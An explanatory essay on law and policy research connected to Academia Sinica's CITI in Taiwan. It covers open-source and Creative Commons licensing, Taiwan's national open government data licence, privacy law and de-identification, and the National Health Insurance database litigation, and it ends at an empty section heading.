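# Academia Sinica's CITI: Law and Policy Research on Open Data, Privacy and Data Governance in Taiwan

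## What is CITI, and who there worked on law and policy?

The Research Center for Information Technology Innovation (CITI) is a computing research centre in Taipei. It is part of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, which runs research institutes across the sciences and humanities. CITI has no law department. Its legal and policy work came from two projects on public licensing, a few researchers who divided their time between CITI and other posts, and computer scientists who studied how to release data about people while protecting their privacy. Few people were involved, and some stayed only a couple of years, but they wrote on questions that Taiwan's government had to settle in the same period: on what terms to release official data, when one body may reuse records collected by another, and how thoroughly to remove identities from those records first.

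### A computing centre

The idea for CITI came from the Institute of Information Science, the academy's older computer science institute. According to an Academia Sinica notice from the time, the academy's Council approved the proposal on 14 October 2006. The Institute planned to hand over to CITI every project then running in its Infocomm Center. CITI opened in February 2007.

In May 2010 the Institute's director explained in Academia Sinica's *Director's Message* that application-oriented projects needed specialists to maintain software and deal with large communities of users. The Institute concentrated on fundamental, long-term research, so the development-heavy work went to CITI: a national programme for digitising archives, grid computing for physicists, a training programme in information security, and a project on free and open source software. The software project already employed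 people to study law, so it brought legal research to CITI, apparently without anyone having planned it as a field for the centre.

Nothing in CITI's official purpose suggests work on law or policy. Academia Sinica founded it to integrate the information technology research scattered across the academy and to support interdisciplinary work, and gives its mission as promoting "the innovation and application of information technologies". CITI organises its research into three thematic centres. For some years these were the Taiwan Information Security Center, the Intelligent & Ubiquitous Computing Center and the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center. By March 2026 Academia Sinica's *活動*, a page of CITI's website, listed centres for information security, for the "smart Internet of Things" and for applications of artificial intelligence. The second is called the Artificial Intelligence of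 Things (AIoT) Center in English, and Wang's *Work Experience* lists him as its executive director from November 2024. The AI centre's stated aim of examining how AI will affect society, the economy and industry is the closest any of the three comes to policy.

CITI is also small, with 15 established research and technical staff in February 2024, according to Academia Sinica's notice of a change of director (2024). The new director, Ai-Chun Pang, specialises in mobile networks and edge computing. Academia Sinica's *Personnel* (2024) gives her term as 1 March 2024 to 28 February 2027.

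### The Open Source Software Foundry

Legal researchers came to CITI through a project called the Open Source Software Foundry (OSSF). Open source software comes with a public licence, a standard licence that gives everyone the same permission to use, change and pass on the source code without asking. The permission often carries conditions. The GNU General Public License (GPL), for instance, obliges anyone who distributes a program built on GPL code to offer the source code on the same terms. A company that ignores this condition infringes copyright. Anyone who wants programmers and firms to adopt open source software therefore has to explain licences to them.

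Sources differ by a year on when OSSF began. The project's own website, OpenFoundry, dates OSSF's launch by the Institute of Information Science to 2003, with sponsorship from the Industrial Development Bureau of the Ministry of Economic Affairs. The Chinese text of Academia Sinica's *OSSF*, a 2008 project description, appears to put the start in 2002. Both may be right, since the same description dates the public opening of the OpenFoundry platform to 2003, and the project may well have begun some months before its website. From 2007, CITI and the National Science Council, then the government's research funding agency, funded the project, and CITI members ran its daily operations.

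OSSF's work was mostly technical. OpenFoundry gave programmers a place to store code, track versions and log bugs, and the staff also ran workshops, visited schools and sent a newsletter every two weeks. But one of the project's three groups dealt only with licences and legal questions. It gave users free advice on software licences, business licensing and government policy, followed legal cases, and tried to help with disputes. The project also compared open source licences and national policies from around the world, and built LicenseWizard, a web tool that helped programmers choose a licence.

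Two pieces from OpenFoundry's *Legal Column* illustrate how its work was closer to practical legal advice than to academic law. One introduced the Common Development and Distribution License, which the American company Sun Microsystems had drafted. Few projects used it, but the columnist thought it worth an article because its wording was clear and it was unlikely to cause serious conflicts with other licences. The other was a checklist for manufacturers about to sell a product containing GPL software. The writer had translated it from advice by the Free Software Foundation Europe and added explanations for Taiwanese readers. When Taiwan's ministries began to publish data and needed terms to publish it under, Academia Sinica therefore had people who had spent years reading licences closely.

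OSSF's end date is as unclear as its start date. Audrey Tang, a programmer who later became Taiwan's digital minister, said that OSSF operated until 2015. Tang, who recalled its early funding as something "we" obtained, added that by then everybody used GitHub, the American code-hosting service, and had little need of a Taiwanese one. One of OSSF's legal researchers dates his own work there to 2016. According to an undated notice on the OpenFoundry site, the project's task was complete and the site would keep running, more or less unchanged, until the end of 2021. The service probably wound down over 2015 and 2016, leaving the website as an archive.

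### Creative Commons Taiwan

The second project applied the same idea to things other than software. Creative Commons is an American non-profit organisation that writes public licences for texts, pictures, music and data. Two of its legal tools recur in Taiwan's debates about government data. The CC BY licence allows any reuse if the user credits the source. A rights holder who uses CC0 gives up all rights in a work, as far as the law allows.

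Creative Commons Taiwan is older than CITI. Tyng-Ruey Chuang, a computer scientist at the Institute of Information Science, had been its public lead since 2003, according to Academia Sinica's *2017 Brochure* (2017). Lin, one of its later legal leads, describes Creative Commons Taiwan and OpenFoundry as projects that Academia Sinica hosted. CITI supplied money and managers to OSSF, but its role in Creative Commons Taiwan is less clear. The connection was through people. Chuang took up a joint appointment at CITI in 2008, and the two lawyers who led the project's legal work between 2011 and 2016 both had CITI affiliations for at least part of that time.

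The project turned to data early. Chuang's *Professional activities* lists two events he organised in Taipei in 2009, three years before the cabinet adopted an open data policy. One was a workshop on the policies and technologies of Creative Commons licences, held alongside the international conference of Taiwan's digital archives programme. The other was a symposium on common-use licences for publicly funded scientific data and publications. Creative Commons Taiwan continued in some form after the arrangement at the academy ended. Lucien C.H. Lin, by then a private consultant, has led the Taiwan chapter since 2018, according to *Lucien C.H. Lin 林誠夏* (2025), a speaker's page from COSCUP, Taiwan's main open source conference.

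### The researchers

Chuang was involved in most of this history. He received his doctorate in computer science from New York University in 1993, joined the Institute of Information Science the next year, and was its deputy director from July 2004 to September 2008. During those years the institute set up CITI and passed projects to it. He was also one of OSSF's principal investigators. The list of research interests in his *Vita* starts with functional programming and ends with the social implications of information technology, which took up more of his time as his career went on. He was a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society in 2011–2012, and in 2014 he added a third appointment, at the academy's Research Center for Humanities and Social Sciences. His later writing with legal scholars concerns what he calls public data, meaning data sets gathered from the activities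 of many people, whether a government or a business holds them.

Jyh-An Lee brought academic legal expertise to CITI. He had practised as a technology lawyer in Taiwan, held a doctorate from Stanford Law School, and taught at National Chengchi University in Taipei from 2009. He was an associate research fellow at CITI from 2012 to 2014, on a joint appointment with the university, and legal lead and co-lead of Creative Commons Taiwan from 2011 to 2014. He is now a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), and his publications from there are not CITI's work. The dates come from his CUHK Faculty of Law profile, *Prof. Jyh-An Lee 李治安教授*.

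Lucien C.H. Lin stayed the longest of the lawyers. He studied technology law and worked on public licensing at Academia Sinica from 2005 to 2016, mostly within OSSF. He succeeded Lee as legal lead of Creative Commons Taiwan and held that role for the last two of those years. CC Global Summit's *Lucien C. H. Lin* (2018) credits him as the main proposer and drafter of the licence Taiwan's government now uses to release its data.

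All three wrote together at least once, in a 2014 paper that is a clear example of CITI legal scholarship and names CITI in each byline. *開放政府資料的基本原則與相關政策議題* ("Basic principles of open government data and related policy issues"; Lee, Lin and Chuang, 2014) explains what open government data are, which aims a government might have in releasing them, and which file formats and licences it should use. Open government data are data that a government publishes in usable formats for anyone to reuse for any purpose. Lee and colleagues recount that on 8 November 2012 the cabinet told its planning commission to carry out an open data policy, for the sake of transparency, quality of life and the needs of industry. Taiwan had already had a freedom of information law since 2005. 莊盈志, in *我國政府資料開放推動策略與展望* ("Open Government Data Strategy and Outlook in Taiwan"), explains that the older law served people's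 right to know what the government holds, while open data serves a right to use it.

Yennun Huang came to policy from engineering. He earned his doctorate at the University of Maryland and became known at AT&T and Bell Labs for software that keeps running when parts of it fail. His work at CITI included security and privacy, including the technical protection of personal data before release. He became acting director on 1 August 2016 and director on 9 October 2017, then acting director again from 9 October 2023 until Pang took over the following March. OSSF was closing at about the time he first became acting director, so he should not get the credit for its licensing work. On 20 May 2024 he became Minister of Digital Affairs, on what a later *Personnel* notice from Academia Sinica (2024) described as a four-year secondment. He served less than sixteen months, as the Ministry of Digital Affairs'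 *Ministers since 2022* (2025) lists his successor as starting on 1 September 2025. OCAC News reported that Huang had resigned to return to the academy.

### Privacy law, and the other centre

A licence settles what people may do with a work or data set under copyright and similar rights, but not whether the holder may release the data at all. Where records describe people, Taiwan's Personal Data Protection Act applies. The legislature passed it in 2010 to replace a 1995 law, and most of it took effect in October 2012. The Act defines personal data as any information that can identify a natural person directly or indirectly, and its examples include names, identity card numbers, fingerprints, medical records and finances. Because indirect identification counts, a hospital record without a name may still be personal data if a date of birth and a rare diagnosis are enough to work out whose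 it is.

Two more terms come up in research on such records. Secondary use means using personal data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for, as when a scientist studies bills that an insurer gathered to pay hospitals. De-identification means processing data so that no one can tell whom they describe. How well this works is both a technical and a legal question, so computer scientists at CITI could contribute.

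Others at Academia Sinica also worked on privacy, and their work is easily credited to CITI by mistake. The academy's law institute, the Institutum Iurisprudentiae, runs an Information Law Center whose subjects include artificial intelligence, surveillance, health data and intellectual property. The Center's offices are at the same street address as OSSF's were, but it is a separate body with its own staff. A work can be safely attributed by the affiliation in the author's byline at the time of writing or, if there is none, by the publisher named on the work.

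By that test, *數位身分證與身分識別問答集*, a set of questions and answers on digital identity cards and identification, is not CITI's, although it concerns both computing and privacy. The Information Law Center published it under its own name on 21 January 2021.

Shun-Ling Chen's work needs more care because OSSF once worked on the same subject. Chen (2006), in *Freedom as in a Self-sustainable Community*, argued that copyright had become so restrictive that it turned a normal process of learning into a series of potential violations. She saw an answer in the free software movement's "copyleft" licences, which require later versions of a program to stay as free as the first. The paper dates from December 2006, two months before CITI opened and nearly eight years before Chen arrived at the law institute. She took up her post there on 1 September 2014 and now co-directs the Information Law Center, according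 to Academia Sinica's *陳舜伶 Shun-Ling Chen*. The Center displays the paper on its website.

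## How should government data be licensed?

Chen did co-write one CITI work, the 2013 book *藏智於民* (roughly "Keeping Knowledge among the People"), with Lin Chia-hung and Tyng-Ruey Chuang. It covers the principles of open government data and its state at the time, and its publication details list CITI and Creative Commons Taiwan. Jyh-An Lee, Lucien Lin and Chuang listed it as a source in their March 2014 paper, which gives detailed advice on how Taiwan should license its data.

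The advice was timely. In February 2013 the cabinet had issued operating principles for ministries to release data openly, free of charge by default and in open formats, but agencies were still writing their own terms of use.

### Two ideas of openness

Lee and colleagues trace "open government" and "open data", which people often use interchangeably, to different origins. "Open government" arose from American disputes over official secrecy in the 1950s. Wallace Parks, counsel to a congressional committee on government information, popularised the phrase in a 1957 law article, although he used it only four times and never defined it. He wanted the government to disclose what it was withholding so the public could hold it to account. "Open data" came from science. Researchers in fields such as space and the life sciences shared data within a project, and the internet later turned the practice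 into a wider movement for letting anyone reuse material. American websites such as GovTrack.us then combined the two ideas by making legislative records easier to find and use, though most of that material was already public.

A government can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other. A ministry that publishes bus timetables, weather readings and restaurant hygiene results makes daily life easier without exposing any official to scrutiny. Lee and colleagues accept better daily life as a proper aim, alongside accountability and economic growth. But they ask the government to know which aim it is pursuing, because its priorities affect which data it releases first and where it spends limited resources. If accountability comes first, for instance, it should release spending records before bus timetables. They also repeat a warning from American critics, who had found agencies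 reposting old data or choosing data sets mainly to avoid anything sensitive.

One objection is that raw data do little for accountability because most citizens cannot interpret them. Tiago Peixoto argued in 2013 that the public depends on skilled intermediaries to do so. Lee and colleagues concede that he may be right, but reply that many releases do make government more transparent, and that organisations and businesses will emerge to analyse the data people care about. They offer no Taiwanese evidence for this forecast. They also cite Peixoto's point that such intermediaries are most likely to be scarce in developing countries, where a government may publish data mostly to look transparent. Taiwan did have g0v, a community of volunteer programmers who work on public problems, which would soon be involved in the licence itself.

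### What is there to license?

A licence permits something the owner could otherwise forbid, so an agency must own a right before it can license it. Ownership is often harder to establish for data than for a photograph.

European law gives the maker of a database a right separate from copyright, even if the contents are bare facts. Taiwan has no such right. Lee and colleagues explain that copyright there protects a database only as a compilation, which means someone must have selected or arranged the contents with some creativity. Many government data sets come straight from machines, without any creative choice. An agency that releases such a table under CC BY may have no right to the credit it asks for.

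CC0 avoids this difficulty because the agency gives up any copyright it has in the table, so users don't have to find out whether the table is a copyright work. Lee and colleagues therefore suggested that Taiwan consider CC0 for its data. They also thought its international familiarity would help the data circulate, and pointed to the United States, where federal works are in the public domain from the start and many people credit this with helping the information industry. For statutes, official documents and other items that Article 9 of Taiwan's Copyright Act excludes from protection, they mentioned the Public Domain Mark, a label for works that no copyright restricts.

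If the government insisted on a licence of its own, they recommended that it copy the second version of Britain's Open Government Licence. That version let users switch to CC BY 4.0, or to a similar open data licence, when the British terms made it awkward to combine data internationally. Without such a clause, anyone merging data from several countries has to reconcile several sets of national terms.

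### The national licence

The government chose the fallback. According to Tang's *License approval request* (2017), drafting began in December 2014 as a g0v project, and the licence was published on the national data portal in July 2015. In an interview transcript published by archive.tw (2017), Tang says the portal previously had terms of use but, strictly speaking, no licence. Taipei and New Taipei had their own licences, Tang adds, while Kaohsiung referred users to the national terms, though no one was sure what those meant in law.

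Not every biography of Lin gives him the main credit for the new licence. One written for COSCUP in 2025 says he took part in the National Development Council's discussions and drafting. Tang's account supports giving Lin the main credit, at least for the first draft. In the archive.tw interview, Tang calls Lin the person "who originally drafted this license" and says that Lin and a colleague named Florence, both from Creative Commons Taiwan, proposed it at a g0v hackathon. Volunteers then revised the draft, and the Council's officials and a cabinet minister worked on it before publication. Tang took part in the revisions, so the account is first-hand but not disinterested. Lin was still at Academia Sinica at the time, but the government, not CITI, published the licence.

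The *Open Government Data License, version 1.0* (2015) allows anyone to copy, adapt and redistribute the data for any purpose, worldwide and free of charge. The permission is irrevocable, and users may pass it on to others. They must credit the agency with a set notice giving its name, the year, the data set and the version. A user who omits the notice is treated as never having had permission. Under clause 4.2, anyone who uses the data in compliance with CC BY 4.0 automatically satisfies the conditions of the Taiwanese licence. The clause does not allow anyone to reissue CC BY material under the Taiwanese terms.

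This is close to what the 2014 paper recommended as second best, and Lin worked on both texts. Tang also remembers being influenced by the Artistic License of the Perl programming language, which was meant to let programmers move to the GPL if they preferred. Tang says Taiwan didn't adopt CC BY 4.0 because it had no Chinese version in 2015. Creative Commons' *Draft of CC 4.0 Traditional Chinese Translation for Public Comments* (2016) supports this, since its text dates from June 2016. Another reason was that Tang expected agencies to be more comfortable with a licence from the government itself. Civic groups had been asking agencies to use Creative Commons licences, but the results depended on which official was in charge. By 2017 Tang thought that if they were starting again, they might just choose CC BY 4.0.

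Oddly, the licence also covers data that copyright does not protect. Clause 1.5 defines "information" as pure records without copyright protection, and every term except the copyright permission applies to them. An agency can therefore ask for credit for a list of temperatures in which it owns no right. Chuang raised this point when Tang submitted the licence to the council that maintains the Open Definition, an international standard for what counts as open data. He wrote that Taiwan had no database right, and that it was unclear to him what an agency could claim in data outside copyright, under this licence or any other. He also noted that nothing expressly stopped someone from adding conditions when passing the data on. The council's acting chair, Herb Lainchbury, replied that the Open Definition did not require a licence to prevent that.

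The council approved the licence by five votes to none, but clause 6.3 remained contentious. It makes users liable to the agency for damage they cause, deliberately or through negligence, by misusing the data, and requires them to reimburse the agency if it has to compensate a third party. Tang recalls that the volunteers debated a duty to compensate and removed it because the Civil Code already covered the matter. The duty seems to have returned in the official version, although Tang remembered no substantial difference between the two versions. Lainchbury read the clause as a fair warning to users. After the vote, however, a participant in the approval discussion called it "the showstopper for OpenStreetMap", the world map that volunteers build from freely reusable data.

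Others have used the conversion clause without difficulty. Debian, a free operating system, has a package of Taiwanese government material whose copyright file lists the licence as compatible with CC BY 4.0. Tang gives the example of a government project to help people type rare Chinese characters, and says its fonts reached Debian under the clause. In Taiwan, the National Palace Museum replaced its own restrictive terms with the national licence. Agencies could still choose another licence that met the Open Definition, but Tang reports that most used the national one. A few may have adopted it without much thought. On one page of the Tainan City Government website, the standard notice still has "OOO (organization's name)" where the agency's name should be.

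### Merging two sets of readings

Suppose an environmental agency in Taiwan publishes hourly dust readings from roadside sensors. A developer wants to merge them with readings a foreign agency released under CC BY 4.0 and publish the combined table for others to build on.

Under CC0, she can simply merge the readings, publish the table under CC BY 4.0 and credit the foreign agency. She doesn't have to credit the Taiwanese agency, but she should still name it so that users can trace a strange number to its source. This holds whether or not the sensor log was ever protected by copyright.

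Under the national licence she can publish the same table on the same CC BY 4.0 terms, with a second attribution line. The agency may stop supplying the readings if it decides they no longer serve the public interest, or if they might infringe someone's rights. She would still be allowed to use what she has already downloaded, but her hourly feed would stop. She might also worry about clause 6.3. Complying with CC BY 4.0 satisfies the "conditions" of the Taiwanese licence, but the wording doesn't make clear whether liability for negligence is one of those conditions.

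Now suppose the agency has written its own terms, which are non-transferable and revocable, as Tang says was traditional. The developer can use the readings in her own app, but she cannot give her users the right to reuse the merged table. The agency could also cancel her permission after she has built a product around the readings. She would have to leave the Taiwanese readings out of the download or ask the agency for permission and wait for an answer.

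Some real terms were even more demanding. The Ministry of Justice's *全國法規資料庫公開資料使用規範* (2015), its rules for reusing data from the national database of laws, reserve the ministry's intellectual property and forbid any use that might harm its interests. They also require makers of mobile apps to link to other agencies' services when the ministry needs it. The ministry amended these rules in the same month that the national licence came out. Since copyright does not cover the text of statutes, the ministry could at most have had rights in the arrangement of the database. Similarly, if there is no copyright in the dust readings, the agency would probably have to rely on a contract with the developer. People who later got the table from her would never have agreed to that contract, but a cautious company would still avoid using the data.

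### Data as a commodity

A good licence gives everyone the same permission, but it doesn't determine which data the government releases or who has the means to use them. Huang Chao-mou (2015), in *新自由主義下開放（政府）資料與商品化的困境分析* ("Open Government Data and the Dilemma of Commodification under Neoliberalism"), argued that Taiwan's officials had come to treat data mainly as a way to sell products. The cabinet's technology advisers had talked of turning government data into gold and quoted European market estimates in the tens of billions of euros. Officials asked civic groups which data had high economic value so that they could open those first. In the 2014 paper's terms, the government had picked economic growth as its aim and was choosing data accordingly.

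Huang Chao-mou identifies three myths in this approach. One is that economic output measures success, which encourages ministries to count data sets and start-ups without asking who uses the data. During a drought that left more than 40,000 hectares of rice fields fallow and cost taxpayers over NT$3 billion in compensation, the economics ministry did not publish clear figures on water supplies in each region. Farmers could have used those figures even if no company saw a market in them. Another myth is that the government can promote the data industry fairly while favouring organisations close to it. For example, a company whose largest corporate shareholder was the finance ministry won the contract for a register of food businesses. Huang concedes that such arrangements may be legal, and does not show that they shut out a better competitor.

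The last myth is that the gains will trickle down, and Huang Chao-mou's evidence against it is weak. He cites official figures showing that the income gap between the richest and poorest fifths of households widened from 5.5 times in 1998 to 6.1 times in 2013. But the cabinet adopted its open data policy only in November 2012, so the figures don't show how open data affected incomes. They do give a reason to doubt that growth helps everyone automatically. The article concludes that data may become a commodity, so long as that is not the first or only reason for releasing them. This is largely compatible with the position of Lee and colleagues, who wanted officials to check each release against its purpose.

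### Training AI on open data

The national licence predates the rush to train AI models on public data, but it settles part of the copyright question. Training involves copying, which the licence permits for any purpose, so a company that trains a model on an agency's data set has the agency's permission if it gives credit.

The requirement to give credit is hard to apply to AI models. A developer can publish a list of the data sets used to build a model, and according to the 2014 paper, the Open Definition allows a list as one way to credit many contributors. It is less clear whether the model, or each answer it produces, is a "derivative work", which the licence defines as an adaptation that reproduces or modifies the original data. If an answer does count, then on a literal reading the developer could lose permission to use the data because the answer lacks an attribution notice. CC0 would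 have avoided this problem because it doesn't require attribution.

Creative Commons licences have a different limit because they are copyright licences, as Creative Commons stresses in its guide to AI training. Many countries have copyright exceptions that allow some training without the owner's permission. Where an exception applies, the developer does not need the licence and is not bound by its conditions. Creative Commons (2025) accepts that its licences therefore have limited application to reuse by machines. The Taiwanese licence may apply more widely, because it treats anyone who uses the data as having accepted all its terms, even for records outside copyright. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce those terms against an AI developer.

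The Taiwanese licence covers only material that the agency owns or may sublicense, and it comes with no warranty. If an agency uploads a consultant's photographs by mistake, the photographer may still object to their use in AI training. Privacy law applies separately to records about people. According to Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI Issue Brief* (2026), copyright law may also treat pirated data sets, or copies taken from behind a paywall, differently from material that the developer was allowed to access.

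In Taiwan these questions have become part of a debate about "sovereign AI", AI that the country can build and run without depending on foreign technology or data. In April 2025 the Control Yuan, the state's watchdog body, reported on TAIDE, a government-backed project to build a language model, and criticised how the cabinet and the digital ministry had carried out the sovereign AI policy. Chang Chung-hsin (2025), in *「主權AI」合法利用著作之精進可能* ("Improving the Lawful Use of Works for Sovereign AI"), looks at the supply of training data from government publications and records, which often raises the questions of who owns the copyright and who may license it. Chang argues that the government should sort out its own material before it asks private owners for theirs. A draft act on the innovative use of data would help. It contains rules on how agencies supply open data and when they may stop, protects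 civil servants who release data from liability, and calls for mechanisms to meet AI's demand for data.

Some owners would rather limit how AI developers use their work. Creative Commons is developing "preference signals", machine-readable labels that indicate to AI crawlers whether, or for what purposes, the owner is willing to have a work used in training. According to CC Taiwan's *CC於2024年AIPREF會議發表對AI訓練列入偏好信號輔助的推動態度* (2025), a summary of the organisation's position, the signals had no legal force at that stage. In July 2025, Lin wrote a blog article about the use of Creative Commons material for AI training. The following month, in the abstract of a COSCUP talk on changing public licences, he wrote that nobody should add restrictions to an existing licence, and that anyone who needs stricter terms should write a new one under a new name so that users don't confuse the two. He considered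 loosening a licence less likely to cause disputes, and planned to discuss supplementary terms that might support sovereign AI.

Terms that reserved government data for Taiwanese models would be the kind of restriction Lin warns against. The national licence lets anyone in any country use the data, and the Open Definition prohibits discrimination between users. An agency that wanted this restriction would therefore have to publish its data under different terms and stop describing the data as open.

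## When may records about people be reused?

A licence can settle who may reuse dust readings because they aren't about people, but copyright can't determine when toll records and hospital bills may be reused. CITI's fullest treatment of this question is Chuang's *公眾資料及其治理：臺灣的情境* ("Public Data and Its Governance: Taiwan in Context"), published in a public policy quarterly in December 2015 with CITI named in the byline.

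### A commons made of people's records

The Chinese word for "public" in the title can also mean "many people", and Chuang intends both senses. Public data come from many people, each of whom keeps a claim over information about themselves. The data are also a common resource that should benefit everyone. The individual claims conflict with the common benefit. If every passenger could veto the use of travel card records, nobody could study the bus network properly, but if the card company decides alone, passengers have no say.

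Chuang turns to Elinor Ostrom for a way to govern both. Ostrom, a Nobel laureate, studied how communities manage shared resources such as irrigation channels. She found many workable arrangements that had some design principles in common, including clear boundaries for both the resource and the group entitled to use it, and rules that suited local conditions. Chuang thinks people could govern shared data in a similar way, with no single person deciding for the rest.

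The analogy is loose. Farmers on the same canal can see who is taking too much water and close the gate, but members of a national insurance scheme can't see who is searching their records, and nobody can call back a data set once others have copied it. Chuang also doesn't explain who would draw the boundaries for a whole country. His practical proposals rely more on a regulator than on self-government.

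### Why removing names fails

Chuang uses two American cases to dispute the simpler answer officials usually give, that records are no longer personal data once identifying details are removed. In 1997, by his account, Massachusetts released the medical insurance records of state employees for research after removing their identities. Latanya Sweeney, a graduate student at MIT, identified Governor William Weld's records using only his birthday, sex and postcode. Thousands of people share any one of these details, but very few share all three, so anyone who knows them from another source can link a name to the diagnosis.

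The internet company AOL made a similar mistake in 2006 when it published three months of searches by 650,000 users. It had replaced their names with codes, but each code still linked all of one person's searches, so readers could identify some of the users.

Records are especially easy to link in Taiwan because citizens use the same identity number almost everywhere. Chuang lists health insurance, income tax, bank accounts, phone contracts and driving licences among its uses. Someone with access to the right systems could look up the cars a person owns, and then the toll points each car has passed.

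Statistics can harm people even when they identify nobody. Chuang imagines a remote township where serious illness is far more common than in the rest of the country. A private insurer that knows an applicant lives there could charge more without seeing that person's medical file. De-identification doesn't prevent this, because the insurer is using a fact about the whole township against the applicant.

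### The motorway tolls

Chuang tests these ideas on Taiwan's electronic motorway tolls. The freeway bureau removes number plates from the toll records but keeps when and where charging started and ended. It publishes these edited records daily for anyone to use. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights (TAHR), a campaign group, had already accused the government of exploiting a loophole in the privacy law to publish them.

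Someone might be traced through these records, though Chuang doesn't describe this happening. Suppose a woman joins the motorway at a quiet rural junction at ten past five every morning. If the published times are exact enough, a neighbour who hears her leave can find the matching entry and learn where she got off. This would be harder at a busy junction in the rush hour, where hundreds of entries might fit.

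Chuang thinks the bureau should first find out what people want. If most of them care about control over their own information, drivers should be able to opt out of every use except toll collection. If they care more about commercial value, the bureau could charge companies for a licence and use the income to subsidise tolls. If they mainly want to know whether the fares are fair, it should use the records to test different fare models.

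Each choice has a drawback. With paid licences, or a rule that the records may only be used to test fares, the data would no longer be open in the 2014 paper's sense. Letting people opt out could spoil the fare tests if, say, daily commuters left in larger numbers than holidaymakers. A majority in favour of selling the records wouldn't obviously give the bureau the right to sell everyone else's, a difficulty Chuang doesn't resolve. The policies would work better together, with people able to opt out whatever the majority prefers.

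### What Chuang recommended

The Personal Data Protection Act requires data holders to use data only for the purpose for which they collected it, with some exceptions. Government and private bodies may reuse data to advance the public interest or with written consent. Academic institutions may use data for necessary research in the public interest if nobody can identify the people concerned. Chuang found each of these exceptions unclear. People disagree about what is in the public interest, there is no fixed standard for when a record is unidentifiable, and many people sign consent forms without knowing what they have agreed to or whether they can withdraw.

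Liu, Li and Tu (2021) were harsher in *Privacy Perils of Open Data and Data Sharing*, arguing that the Act had made privacy in Taiwan worse. They also criticised its vague term "public interest" and its lack of a right to opt out. Liu had a joint appointment at Academia Sinica's law institute, so this is not CITI's work either.

Chuang's main recommendation was to create an independent data protection authority. In 2015, ministries and local governments supervised the private bodies within their remits, while an agency that wanted to release its own records judged for itself whether it had removed enough identifying information. Hong Kong had set up its privacy commissioner's office before its ordinance took effect in 1996. An authority in Taiwan could look into complaints and check what agencies had done to records they said were de-identified.

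He also wanted agencies to publish their de-identification methods and invite outsiders to test them. A method that works only while it is secret stops protecting the data once it leaks, and by then the data have already been released. The tests would therefore have to come before release. Finally, he asked the government to publish the source code of programs that calculate matters affecting citizens' rights, such as toll distances and pension contributions, so that people could look for mistakes or systematic bias.

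### The health insurance database

Chuang cited the health insurance agency as an example of a body whose claims nobody could check. The agency said it had de-identified the medical records it released but had not disclosed how, and a lawsuit over those records was already under way.

National Health Insurance began in 1995 and covers about 99 per cent of the population. According to Chen and Tsai (2024), of National Taiwan University Hospital's ethics centre, the insurer began building a research database with the National Health Research Institutes in 1998 and opened it to users in 2000. A government centre founded in 2008 combined the insurance records with other data, including the cancer register and causes of death. In June 2012 TAHR and other campaigners sent formal letters demanding that the insurer stop using their records for anything but insurance. The insurer refused, and they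 sued.

The case took ten years. The Taipei High Administrative Court ruled against the campaigners in May 2014. The Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back for another hearing, but in January 2017 it made a final ruling for the agency. In December 2017, seven individuals petitioned the Constitutional Court. They objected that the law did not distinguish between small and very large collections of data, and that it let agencies build compulsory databases under statutes that only established those agencies.

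In its brief to the Constitutional Court, the insurance agency argued that those same statutes, together with the National Health Insurance Act, defined its legal duties clearly enough. It cited earlier rulings that information privacy is not absolute, and that how much detail a law needs depends on how heavily it restricts a right. The agency also defends reuse by pointing to research. In a leaflet, it credits the database with more than 9,000 published papers, and in its questions and answers of August 2025 it lists better care, disease monitoring and policymaking among the benefits.

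These arguments support research more strongly than they support denying patients an opt-out. Patients who opt out may differ from those who stay, which would distort the results. Weng Yi-hung (2022), a law professor at Shih Hsin University, addressed this concern in slides on Britain's experience with health data, and thought research could tolerate an opt-out rate of 5.35 per cent. That is reassuring only if Taiwan's rate stays similarly low and the people who opt out aren't concentrated among patients with a particular disease. Some groups have more reason to opt out than others. According to the Open Culture Foundation's *強化隱私* (2024) ("Empowering Privacy"), a campaigner reported that sexual minorities and people with HIV were particularly worried that others would learn their medical history.

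Academia Sinica was involved in the case through its law institute, not through CITI. Chiou Wen-Tsong (2018), in *被淘空的法律保留與變質的資訊隱私憲法保障*, criticized the 2017 ruling for allowing compulsory research on incompletely de-identified records merely because it made fuller use of the data. He proposed that courts apply stricter tests to more serious intrusions on privacy. Chiou later represented the petitioners before the Constitutional Court.

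Chuang had ties to the campaigners too. He edited the spring 2014 issue of TAHR's quarterly, on citizenship in the digital age, according to Academia Sinica's *Publications*. In his 2015 article, he describes the lawsuit sympathetically and shares some of TAHR's aims. But TAHR was already demanding a way to opt out of the database in 2012, so their shared aims are not evidence that he influenced the case.

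### What the court decided

In *111年憲判字第13號判決* (2022), issued on 12 August, the Constitutional Court ruled partly for each side. It upheld the rule that allows research on medical records without consent where the research is necessary and nobody can identify the patients, so researchers could in principle go on using the database.

The court objected to the lack of protections around that rule. According to a health ministry document, it found that Taiwan's lack of independent supervision left privacy insufficiently protected and risked breaching the constitution. It also held that the existing laws were unconstitutional in two respects. They didn't specify clearly enough who could store, transmit and use the insurance records, for what purposes and with what safeguards, and they gave people no way to stop reuse. The court allowed three years to fix these problems.

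Lawmakers missed the deadline by several months. The insurance agency nevertheless began accepting opt-out requests on 12 August 2025, exactly three years after the judgment, and ran the scheme under interim administrative rules. The legislature passed the National Health Insurance Data Management Act on 2 December, and the president promulgated it on 19 December.

Under the Act, anyone can withdraw all or part of their records from secondary use. The agency has 30 days to mark the records, and the withdrawal doesn't affect research already done. The National Health Insurance Administration's *全民健康保險資料管理條例 QA* (2025) tells people that they can apply at a counter or through its phone app, may change their minds later, and will keep the same insurance benefits. Even after a withdrawal, the agency may have to supply the records to courts, prosecutors and government bodies carrying out legal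 duties, and it may supply them to a government body to avert urgent danger to people or property.

When the Act takes effect, the authorities must stop accepting research applications for 30 days. Anyone who hasn't objected by the end of that period is treated as having consented, but can still withdraw later. On its *Data protection law in Taiwan* page, TAHR asks whether there is really no better way to secure consent than letting people withdraw afterwards. According to the Open Culture Foundation, the court did not require the agency to ask people first.

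Applicants may not use the records for commercial profit, and companies are not listed as eligible research applicants. But if approved research brings industrial benefits within fifteen years, the applicant must pay a share into the insurance fund. This slightly resembles Chuang's idea of using licence fees to subsidise tolls, although companies can't buy access under the Act. Unauthorised use can bring a fine of up to NT$10 million (about US$318,000 by Taiwan News's conversion).

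The Act does less to protect the imaginary township. A resident who opts out removes one set of records, but a study of everyone else may still find that illness is unusually common there. An insurance company couldn't apply for the data, but it could read the published paper. As for open methods, the ministry must set regulations for how the insurer that holds the records replaces identities with codes, but the Act doesn't provide for outsiders to test the result.

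### An authority on paper

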